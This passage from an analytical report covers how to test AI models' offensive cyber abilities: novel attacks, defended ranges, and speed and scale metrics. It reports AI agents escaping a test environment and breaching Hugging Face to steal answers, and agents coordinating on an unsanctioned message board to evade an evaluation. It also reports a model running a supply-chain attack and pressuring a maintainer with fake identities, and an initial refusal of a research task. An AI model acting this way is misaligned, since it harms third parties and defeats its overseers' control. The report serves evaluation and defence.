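Testers can give two or more experts each successful attack without telling them which model produced it. The experts find the closest published attack and decide whether the two attacks differ in the flaw, the exploit method or the general technique. Testers then publish how often the experts agreed. If the experts often disagree about what counts as a new exploit method, a claim that a model invented three new methods doesn't mean much.

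Checking a new attack can be slow. Mythos Preview came up with its AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Neither was an expert in cryptography, so specialists might have been faster. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs from start to finish on a computer.

Counting discoveries isn't a good substitute. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality", but a count would treat them as equal.

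Testers also need to ask the model for new attacks. When Anthropic first had the model work on AES, the model responded that nobody could improve on the known attacks and refused to try. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own setup to search for new ideas. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have wrongly reported that the model couldn't find a new attack on AES.

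Encouraging a model during the task doesn't always help. Lee and Brumley added reminders, for example when a model had gone a long time without submitting anything. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Trying several approaches and reporting the result of each is safer.

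### Repeated trials and budgets

A single attempt often misses what a model can do. On the 18 V8 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it typically succeeded in two of three attempts. Models are probably less reliable at finding new ideas, as the copy that rejected the key idea for HAWK suggests.

The HAWK and AES results don't include the number of failures. Anthropic also lists practical attacks on weakened versions of two more ciphers and small improvements against three other algorithms, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how often the model failed. A model that finds a new attack on one cipher in three is more capable than one that finds a new attack on one in a hundred. Testers should choose the targets beforehand and publish every result, including the runs that found nothing.

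Failures are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless it has been tested enough times. If a model fails 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Astra's failure on all seven of Irregular's top-tier challenges is compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on challenges like them.

Testers must also decide how much computing effort to allow. Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They argue that a spending limit penalizes models with high prices, and that a time limit penalizes models whose provider is slow that day. The turn limit is a good way to compare models, but it also cut Sol's score on OpenAI's newer test by half, and a real attacker would have no such limit. An attacker cares about money and time, so testers who want to estimate danger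 should report how success rises with both.

Budgets matter even more in a search for new methods. Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost $204 each on average. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws therefore cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model fully exploited. The attack on HAWK cost about 490 times as much as an average ExploitBench attempt. If Anthropic had stopped after spending $204, it would almost certainly have concluded that the model couldn't break HAWK.

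## Testing whether a model adapts to unfamiliar defenses

A model doesn't need a new attack if it can change an old one when a defense blocks it. A coverage score is weak evidence of this ability, because the tester normally records only that a technique worked on one system in one configuration.

### How a defense turns a pass into a failure

In the invented payroll attack, the intruder copied login credentials from the memory of the clerk's computer. Suppose a model has passed a task for that technique on a practice machine and then attacks a better-defended company.

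If the company has closed the gap the model relied on by updating its computers, the model needs another procedure for the same technique, or another technique. If security software watches that part of the memory, the copying may still work but set off an alert, so the model has to find a less detectable method or do without the secrets. If someone reads the alert and resets the clerk's password, the secrets soon become useless, even though the model copied them correctly.

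*Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also scored the model on an exploit test with the top two bugs removed. Its total success rate remained high at 85.2%, but its rate of full code execution dropped to 4.4%, so nearly all its remaining successes must have been partial.

Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better without the two bugs. The suggested explanation is that Sonnet could identify the bugs but not exploit them, and that it explored more widely once they were gone. If so, Sonnet did worse with the bugs present partly because it kept trying to exploit them.

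### AISI's attack ranges

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges built by AISI that provide much of the public evidence on whole attacks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. In both, the model starts with access to the network and has to work its way through it. Few of the misusers in Anthropic's study had Claude work its way through a network.

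The table gives the main results for 2026. The newest come from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Reported | Model | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps, of 32 | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | No |
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
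| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | About 22 | No |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | None reported | 11 | Not given |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 | Not given |
| July | Leading US models, unnamed | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 | Not given |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and AISI's slightly later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* All these results predate GPT-6 Astra.

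Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be much better at this cyber range than the older one. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because even failed attempts count toward it. Its rise from 16 to 28.5 within a few months is hard to attribute to chance.

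The early limit on industrial control systems no longer holds for every model. AISI reported in May that the newer Mythos Preview was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. AISI had said in April that Mythos Preview's earlier failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range.

Skill at single tasks doesn't carry over fully even to an undefended network. AISI estimates that each of its six longest single tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But the newer version failed four of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. Some of those attempts might have succeeded with more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), since AISI found that models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million.

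None of the results in the table involved active defenders. AISI's ranges also had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, and NIST adds that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. A model could therefore keep trying different attacks, however many alerts it set off, until it found a route that worked. AISI concluded in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

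AISI said at the time that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, and in May it said it was adding active defenses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that its ranges still had no active defenses in July. AISI's list of blog posts up to October 26, 2026 doesn't mention a result from a defended range.

The step counts also don't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved three short tasks in which it had to adapt after its first approach failed, so it can sometimes change course. But those tasks were too short to show whether it can sustain a long plan, so either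 explanation could be right.

### Tests that add defenses

*PACEbench* (2025) requires a model to get past defenses before it can exploit known flaws. The passive defenses include firewalls that filter requests to a website and systems that detect intrusions. The active ones are honeypots (decoys that lure attackers) and systems that block intrusions automatically. These defenses are products, with no human defender trying to anticipate the model's next move.

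*PACEbench* has four kinds of scenario: single, blended, chained and defense. This is a sensible way to make a test gradually more realistic. But testers can attribute a lower score in the defense scenarios to the defenses only if they also tested the model on the same flaws without them. Otherwise, the flaws themselves may have been harder to exploit.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the collection of tests mentioned earlier, includes attack-and-defense contests, in which competitors attack each other's systems while protecting their own. Leading models at the time scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20 to 40% in multi-step contests of this kind. Opponents who fight back may be one reason for the gap, but contests differ from knowledge tests in almost every other way too, and the models are now old.

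Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes closest to testing adaptation. Irregular starts from real incidents and works out what the attackers decided at each point and what constrained them. It turns this into an attack tree (a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step) and builds a new, private network around it. Monitoring tools in the network respond to what the attacker does, and simulated employees, some more suspicious than others, respond to attempts to trick them.

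Because the tree has branches, a model can take a wrong turn and have to backtrack. Irregular records wrong turns, dead ends and poor troubleshooting, and checks whether the model's understanding of the network is still accurate. It concedes that its measurements of how errors build up are coarse, and that a simulation can't fully reproduce real defenses or real people.

Irregular's results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show a large improvement on these long attacks:

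| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Short tasks: attacks in a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra could solve nine scenarios and Sol six. When each of those scenarios is weighted equally, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts and Sol in 45%, so Astra is also more reliable.

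Astra has probably become better at recovering from failure, since an attack with many steps rarely goes as planned. But Irregular published the two models' success rates, not how often they recovered. A model that planned better and made fewer mistakes would get the same scores. The share of failed first approaches that still ended in success, if published for both models, would show whether Astra recovers more often.

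Astra's success on long attacks doubled while its evasion score hardly changed, so its progress must have come mostly from something other than better evasion. The evasion score is imprecise because there were only 22 short tasks across the three categories. Still, it fits with Astra's failure against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, despite the zero-days it found. Both results suggest that good monitoring may still hinder Astra.

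### An old technique that testers didn't expect

A model that can't get through by the intended route may choose one its testers didn't anticipate. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

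This is a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the target trusts instead of attacking the target directly. Attackers have done this for years, and ATT&CK lists it as Supply Chain Compromise. AISI had not expected a model to go this far to finish an exercise.

The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward more creative and more transgressive solutions. But the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so this isn't the whole explanation.

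AISI then designed a test for this behavior. Each simulation gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool response, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. OpenAI's system card for Astra confirms that the model carried out supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 simulations (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs.

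Changing the instructions cut the rate of Supply Chain Compromise from 12% to 0.4% without changing what Astra was able to do. A coverage score could show that a model can carry out this technique, but not how often it would do so under a given set of instructions.

It is less clear how often Astra would do this outside a simulation. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognized a simulation, the 12% would be a much weaker guide to its behavior on real networks. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the card. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before acting outside the rules, so a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could still attack real systems.

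### A test that changes only the defenses

A tester can measure adaptation by keeping the required techniques fixed, changing the defenses and seeing how far success falls. The procedure could go as follows:

1. Build a practice network with a common, well-documented security product, and list the ATT&CK techniques that an attack on it requires. This is the baseline.
2. Make a patched copy. Fix the weakness that models usually exploit first, but leave another one that requires the same technique.
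3. Make a monitored copy with new detection rules, and end the run after a set number of alerts.
4. Make a staffed copy, in which people respond to alerts by resetting passwords and disconnecting machines.
5. Have human experts complete every copy using only the listed techniques.
6. Run each model many times on the baseline and on each copy, with the same tools, budget and instructions. Don't tell it which defenses to expect.
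7. Calculate the drop in success for each copy, and read the logs to see what the model did after its first approach failed.

The baseline needs some security because avoiding detection is part of ATT&CK, under the tactics Stealth and Defense Impairment. If the baseline had no monitoring, the monitored copy would require techniques that the baseline didn't, and a drop in performance might only show that the model had never learned them. With monitoring in both, the listed techniques stay the same and only the procedures have to change.

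The new detection rules should be private, because a model's training data may describe the weak points of a commercial product. The model could then recall a way past the defense rather than work one out.

Without the check by human experts, a tester might make the common mistake of reporting that a model can't adapt when the task was impossible. AISI's tool Inspect Cyber lets testers produce several variants of one evaluation and encourages them to verify that each is solvable.

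The staffed copy is the most realistic and the hardest to standardize. Two security analysts may respond differently to the same alert, and the same analyst may get tired or start to recognize a model's habits. Testers could have the analysts follow a fixed script, such as resetting a password ten minutes after an alert. This makes runs comparable but the defenders more predictable than real ones. Running some attempts with the script and some without it would be worthwhile.

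A copy of a real network would be a better starting point than an invented one. AISI has had models search for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. AISI did this to fix problems, but researchers could also use a similar copy to test how models cope with a working organization's defenses.

Given what happened in July, the networks should have no open internet access, and someone should watch the runs live. Models seem most likely to look for a way around the rules when a task is harder, and blocking the usual route makes it harder. Testers also need to check every success for shortcuts, because a model that gets the flag without encountering the new defense hasn't adapted to it, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

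### Equal coverage, unequal drops

Suppose two invented models, E and F, can perform exactly the same ATT&CK techniques. Each finishes the baseline in 80 of 100 runs. The testers then change the defenses:

| Model | Baseline | New defenses | Drop (95% interval) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 70% | 10 points (−2 to 22) | 88% |
| F | 80% | 20% | 60 points (49 to 71) | 25% |

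The intervals use the standard error for the difference between two rates, √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*), where *p*₀ is the success rate on the baseline, *p*₁ is the success rate with the new defenses and *n* is the number of runs in each condition.

F clearly depends on the old defenses. E may have lost nothing, because its interval includes zero. The testers would need about 290 runs on each network, or 580 per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 10 points. AISI estimated that one full run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, the comparison would cost about $49,000 per model. Ten runs on each network would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as F's, but not one as small as E's.

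A small difference in adaptability can produce a large gap in a long attack. Suppose the new defenses block the attack at five points, and a model has the same chance of getting past each one. E would need a chance of about 97% at each point to keep 88% of its success, while F would need only about 76% to keep 25%. A test with one blocked step would therefore show a much smaller gap between the two models than the full attack would.

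To find the likely cause of the drop, the testers should compare F's results on the copies. If F does badly on the patched copy, where noisy actions carry no penalty, it probably has trouble switching to a different approach. The logs might show it trying small variations of the blocked step until its budget runs out. If F does well there but badly on the monitored copy, the problem is more likely to be poor stealth, and F may have been thrown out before it could adapt.

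When models start from different baselines, the share of baseline success each one keeps is a better measure than the drop in percentage points, because a model that finishes only 20% of baseline runs can't fall by more than 20 points. The share can exceed 100% if a model does better after the change, as Sonnet 4.6 did when the top two bugs disappeared. A weak model might also improve on a patched copy if the patch removes a tempting dead end.

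A coverage count could fail to show any difference between E and F, even if the testers repeated the count on the defended network. 3CB counts a single success in any attempt as a pass, so F would have a 99% chance of passing within 20 attempts and would then get credit for every technique the attack requires.

An assessor could reasonably conclude that E is a greater threat than F to well-defended companies, but F is still a threat to them. If an attacker used F against ten companies with similar defenses, and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of getting into at least one would be about 89%.

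## Measuring the speed and scale of AI attacks

If an attacker used model F against two companies instead of ten, the chance of getting into at least one would fall from 89% to 36%. F's coverage score would stay the same, because a technique label doesn't record how fast or how often an attacker performed the technique, how many targets they attacked, or how much it cost.

Assessors interested in speed and scale therefore need other data. Two intrusions in 2026 provide some, but the figures from both are easy to misread.

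### Two weeks of work in under ten hours

Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which one attacker used several AI agents to break into a company. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the intrusion took less than 10 hours and involved more than 50 ATT&CK techniques. Unit 42 compares its impact to a coordinated effort by several red teams, which would normally take about two weeks. The same ATT&CK techniques would be recorded for those teams, so the list of techniques doesn't show the difference in speed.

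The attacker got in through a weakness in a public interface to the company's software. The agents then mapped the network, found passwords and access tokens that developers had left in code, and used them to take over the system that stored the company's most important secrets. None of this required a previously unknown vulnerability. The attacker set the goals and made the major decisions, while the agents worked in parallel and changed their plans as results came in. The agents also wrote an 80-page audit of the company's security.

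The size of the speed-up depends on how one counts two weeks:

| Human baseline | Hours | Speed-up over a 10-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks on the calendar | 336 | 34-fold |
| Two working weeks | 80 | 8-fold |
| Two working weeks for 12 people (an invented team size) | 960 | 96-fold |

The true figures would be somewhat higher because the attack took less than 10 hours. The first row matters most to defenders because it shows how much less time they have to react. The second row is a fairer comparison of working pace, since much of the 34-fold gain comes from agents working through nights and weekends. The third row is closer to what an attacker saves in labor, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many people its comparison assumes.

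All three figures depend on Unit 42's estimate of how long the job would take humans. If real red teams could have done it in one week, every figure would halve. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against AI attacks, so it has some interest in reporting large figures. A better comparison would have human experts attack a copy of the same network.

Palo Alto Networks also analyzed 750 incidents for its 2026 report. In the fastest of them, attackers stole data 72 minutes after entry, down from nearly five hours in an earlier report, according to CSO Online's *Cyber attacks enabled by basic failings, Palo Alto analysis finds* (2026). That is much shorter than Unit 42's ten hours, but the 72 minutes end when data is stolen, whereas the ten hours include taking over much of a company's infrastructure.

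### 17,600 actions at Hugging Face

In the other case, in July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline. The company's investigators believe the AI was trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the tasks.

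The AI got out through a zero-day in software that the test environment used to download packages. It got into Hugging Face through weaknesses in how the company processed datasets, which let a malicious dataset run code on a server.

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. That is 107.8 hours, so the average was about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how uneven the pace was:

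| Day | Actions | Hours in the record | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | 21.5 | 176 |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | 24 | 47 |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | 24 | 320 |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | 24 | 162 |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | 14.2 | 79 |

The rate of 163 actions an hour is better evidence of the attack's scale than of how fast any one agent worked. It first looked like the pace of one or two agents, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, a figure OpenAI confirmed (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). The recovered actions average only 25 per agent, or about one every four hours if all the agents were active throughout. More likely, many agents ran briefly, and the investigators recovered only part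 of what they did.

The rate also depends on what counts as an action. The investigators sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups, and counting groups gives 58 an hour instead of 163.

The length of the attack also depends on what is measured. The whole record covers four and a half days, and the AI spent about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems, according to a company passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The AI took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from a first foothold to full control of machines in one of the company's clusters (Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026)).

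### Six measures

An assessor could avoid most of these ambiguities by fixing definitions before a test:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to reach a goal | Hours from a stated start to a stated goal, reported as the share of all runs that get there by each deadline |
| Actions per hour | Actions of one defined kind divided by hours, for the whole attack and per agent |
| Targets handled at once | Separate networks under attack at the same time, with the success rate on each |
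| Human decisions needed | Choices a person makes per successful attack, and the minutes they take |
| Cost per success | The cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes |
| Persistence after failure | How often the model tries a different route after one fails, and how long it keeps going |

Time to reach a goal is probably the most useful of the six measures, provided the tester includes failed runs. If four of ten runs reach the goal in an average of three hours and the rest never reach it, that average covers fewer than half of the runs.

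Actions per hour is the weakest of these measures. An ordinary scanning program can send thousands of requests a second without achieving anything, and a skilled attacker may need fewer actions than an unskilled one, judging by the step counts from MITRE's simulated network. The rate is mainly useful for estimating how much activity defenders will have to sort through.

The number of targets an attacker can handle depends closely on how many decisions each attack needs from a person. Suppose each attack needs five decisions, at ten minutes each. One operator can then supervise nine attacks in an eight-hour day. If each attack needs only one decision, the same operator can supervise 48, even if the agents are no faster or more skilled. Anthropic estimated four to six critical human decisions per campaign for GTG-1002. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered, apparently involved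 none.

In some of the incidents Palo Alto Networks studied, attackers were active in as many as ten parts of a target at once, such as its cloud systems and employees' computers, SecurityBrief Asia reports. Testers should count these parts separately from the number of victims, because attacking more parts of one company makes the response harder there but doesn't put more companies at risk.

A model that succeeds less often can still cost less per success. A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts at $120 each costs $200 per success, while one that succeeds in 10% at $8 each costs $80. An attacker with many possible victims might therefore prefer the weaker model. In Unit 42's case, the attacker used stolen keys to run AI models at the victim's expense. Testers should therefore report the full price of the computing power and treat it as an upper limit on what a thief would pay.

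Persistence here means continuing after a failure, whereas ATT&CK's Persistence tactic means keeping access to a system. The attacker Unit 42 described tried to plant backdoors in the company's infrastructure code, but a rule protecting the code from unapproved changes stopped the attempt. The attacker still obtained keys to the company's cloud services. In a test, only a substantially different route should count as a new try, so that a model doesn't appear persistent for repeating one failed command 500 times.

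Testers should measure persistence for the whole group of agents, because one agent may give up on a route that another then completes, as happened with Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK. According to METR, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while working out how to get past the evaluation.

### From volume to harm

The AI's 17,600 actions at Hugging Face gave it access to five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test it was trying to cheat on. The intrusion was serious, because the AI also took credentials and the company had to rebuild the affected machines. But an attacker who wanted to cause damage could have caused far more with the same access, without taking more actions.

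Software flaws offer a larger test of whether volume leads to harm. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by November 13, and cites another tracker's total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. It lists 1,363 flaws as exploited in 2026, or about 1.4% of the total.

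*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's own analysis, shows that share falling from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Recorded flaws rose 45% in that half-year compared with the previous one, while newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. A plausible explanation is that attackers already had more flaws than they could use, so finding more did little to increase exploitation.

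The steady 1.4% since then is less reassuring, because the monthly number of exploited flaws may have more than doubled. Garrity counted 495 in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If the November total counts the same thing, VulnCheck added another 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. In that case, the share stayed flat only because the number of recorded flaws rose just as fast. Some of the 868 may be older cases that VulnCheck learned of late, so the real increase could be smaller.

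Google's much narrower count has also risen. Its analysts found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The analysts attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately omits the share of recorded flaws that have been exploited. More organizations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws, which raises the number on record without making any software less safe. A falling share may therefore reflect better record-keeping as well as wasted effort by attackers.

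Flaws found with AI don't seem especially dangerous so far. Garrity identified 1,061 of them, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. People reported these flaws so that the software's makers could fix them. Attackers who find flaws with AI have a strong reason to keep them secret, so their finds would mostly be missing from this sample.

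Counts of exploited flaws have the same limitation as technique labels, since a flaw used against one company counts as much as a flaw used against 10,000. They also leave out the cost of defense, which a company can incur even if no one ever attacks it. For example, Bank of America reportedly brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found (Madgula, 2026, *100,000 Bugs And Counting*).

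### Defenses timed for human attackers

An analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, concluded that the operator's speed and autonomy were new at Hugging Face, "not the moves it makes" (SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*). On that view, AI makes familiar attacks faster, but a large enough increase in speed can stop some defenses from working at all.

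A defense that relies on people noticing and reacting works only if

*d* + *r* < *t*

where *d* is the time to detect the attack, *r* is the time to respond and *t* is the time the attacker needs. Suppose the company in the payroll example reads its alerts the next morning and then takes two hours to shut an intruder out, 16 hours in all. It easily stops an intruder who needs two weeks. It also stops one who works ten times as fast and needs 34 hours. An intruder who works 34 times as fast needs only 10 hours and finishes before anyone reads the alert. Going faster still would gain this intruder very little.

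Hugging Face may have detected its intrusion too late. The AI gained full control of some machines in under five hours, and about two-thirds of its recovered actions took place on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches someone on duty within minutes on any day. This change would also help against human attackers, who also work weekends.

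Other defenses, such as the rule that blocked the backdoors in Unit 42's case or a software patch, work no matter how fast the attacker is. Scale threatens these defenses more than speed does, because hundreds of agents can look for a system where someone forgot to apply the rule or the patch.

Until the patch is installed, however, attackers may exploit the flaw. According to Tenable (2026), Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches shows that the median time organizations take to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. By these medians, organizations still patch before flaws are listed as exploited, but the gap has shrunk from 88 days to 37. The comparison is rough because the two medians may cover different flaws and start from different dates.

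Medians also don't show the worst cases. About 23% of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data were attacked on or before the day they were published, when faster patching could hardly have helped. That share was higher in 2025, at 29%, so the problem isn't new and AI hasn't obviously made it worse. CISA now requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but even that can be too slow. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88% of attacks using a publicly available demonstration of a flaw began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release.

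Speed can also make attacks easier to detect. Unit 42 advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of requests and many logins at once, which are hard to avoid when agents work in parallel. It also advises having software cut off accounts automatically. At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

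A tester can measure the effect of speed directly by varying the defenders' response time. In the staffed practice network from the previous section, the defenders could shut the attacker out after one hour in some runs, ten hours in others and two weeks in the rest. The tester would then report how often each model reached the goal first. Two invented models, G and H, which can perform the same techniques, might score as follows:

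| Defenders shut the attacker out after | G reaches the goal first | H reaches the goal first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 40% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 55% |
| 2 weeks | 90% | 60% |

G is the greater threat to a company that takes days to react, and H to one that reacts within the hour. Ranking them by a single success rate with no time limit would put G first for both companies. The tester should also publish the number of agents and the computing power used for each result, because an attacker who can afford ten times as many agents may move G's 50% into the first row.

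## How much attack behavior the catalog leaves out

G and H differ only in speed, and an attacker could use either model with only the techniques already in ATT&CK. If most real attacks are like this, a coverage score leaves out less than its critics think. The attacks of 2026 give this view considerable support.

### Known methods in real attacks

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs built for red teams that let AI agents run much of an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's statement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency added that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, but the frameworks make searching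 fast, exhaustive and cheap. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses at scale.

Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports the statement more broadly, saying that the attacks aren't novel either. Martin's direct quotation is about weaknesses in the victims' systems, and an attacker can exploit a known weakness in a new way. So the NCSC's own words are good evidence about those weaknesses, but less so about attack techniques.

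Individual cases, though, also show AI using known techniques. Johnson describes an attacker who asked an AI agent to find a way into a named healthcare organization in Argentina, without advising it how. The agent got in after 90 minutes through SQL injection, which ATT&CK has long included under Exploit Public-Facing Application. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers a January 2026 break-in at a Mexican water utility, in which Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's models analyzed the collected data. Many of the techniques were already well documented in public, and Dragos thinks the attack was distinctive for how quickly the models put them to use.

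AI models also tend to use simple methods when nobody has told them to attack a real system. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most of these cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The zero-day that OpenAI's agents used on their way to Hugging Face was an exception.

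This fits what security companies saw before AI agents were common. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues in a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* that attackers have used largely the same small set of techniques for years, and that much of the apparent change is an illusion. Anthropic's data on AI misuse show some of the same concentration. Guru and colleagues found that 574 of the 832 actors, or 69%, used Claude for the same technique, Develop Capabilities. That technique and the next three most common make up at least 14% of observations, although the actors used 482 different entries.

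Verizon, using much of the same data, found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, which also supports the case for coverage. But those actions could come from a large share of attackers. If each attacker uses 16 techniques and the uncommon ones are spread evenly, a rate of 2.5% means that about a third of attackers (1 − 0.975¹⁶) use at least one. Even these attackers may not have done anything new, because uncommon techniques can also be in the catalog.

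The NCSC had predicted roughly this. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported that the agency expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals. ATT&CK classifies these goals as tactics, so its tactics should stay much the same.

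Attackers are also likely to keep using old methods because new techniques take time to develop and aren't needed while thousands of organizations leave known weaknesses open. But this makes the evidence a weaker guide to what AI *could* do, because an attacker who gets in with an old password hasn't tested whether the model could have invented a new technique.

One week after its November post, the NCSC published a much more worried one, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI has built. AISI hadn't planted a flaw in the range, so the models had to find their own way through. The two posts are compatible. Many of the attackers in the first one used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and they needed only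 to beat poor defenses. Their choices in November are weak evidence of what better models will do against organizations that have fixed the basics.

### What detectors and analysts miss

New methods are also less likely to reach the records that seem to show there are none.

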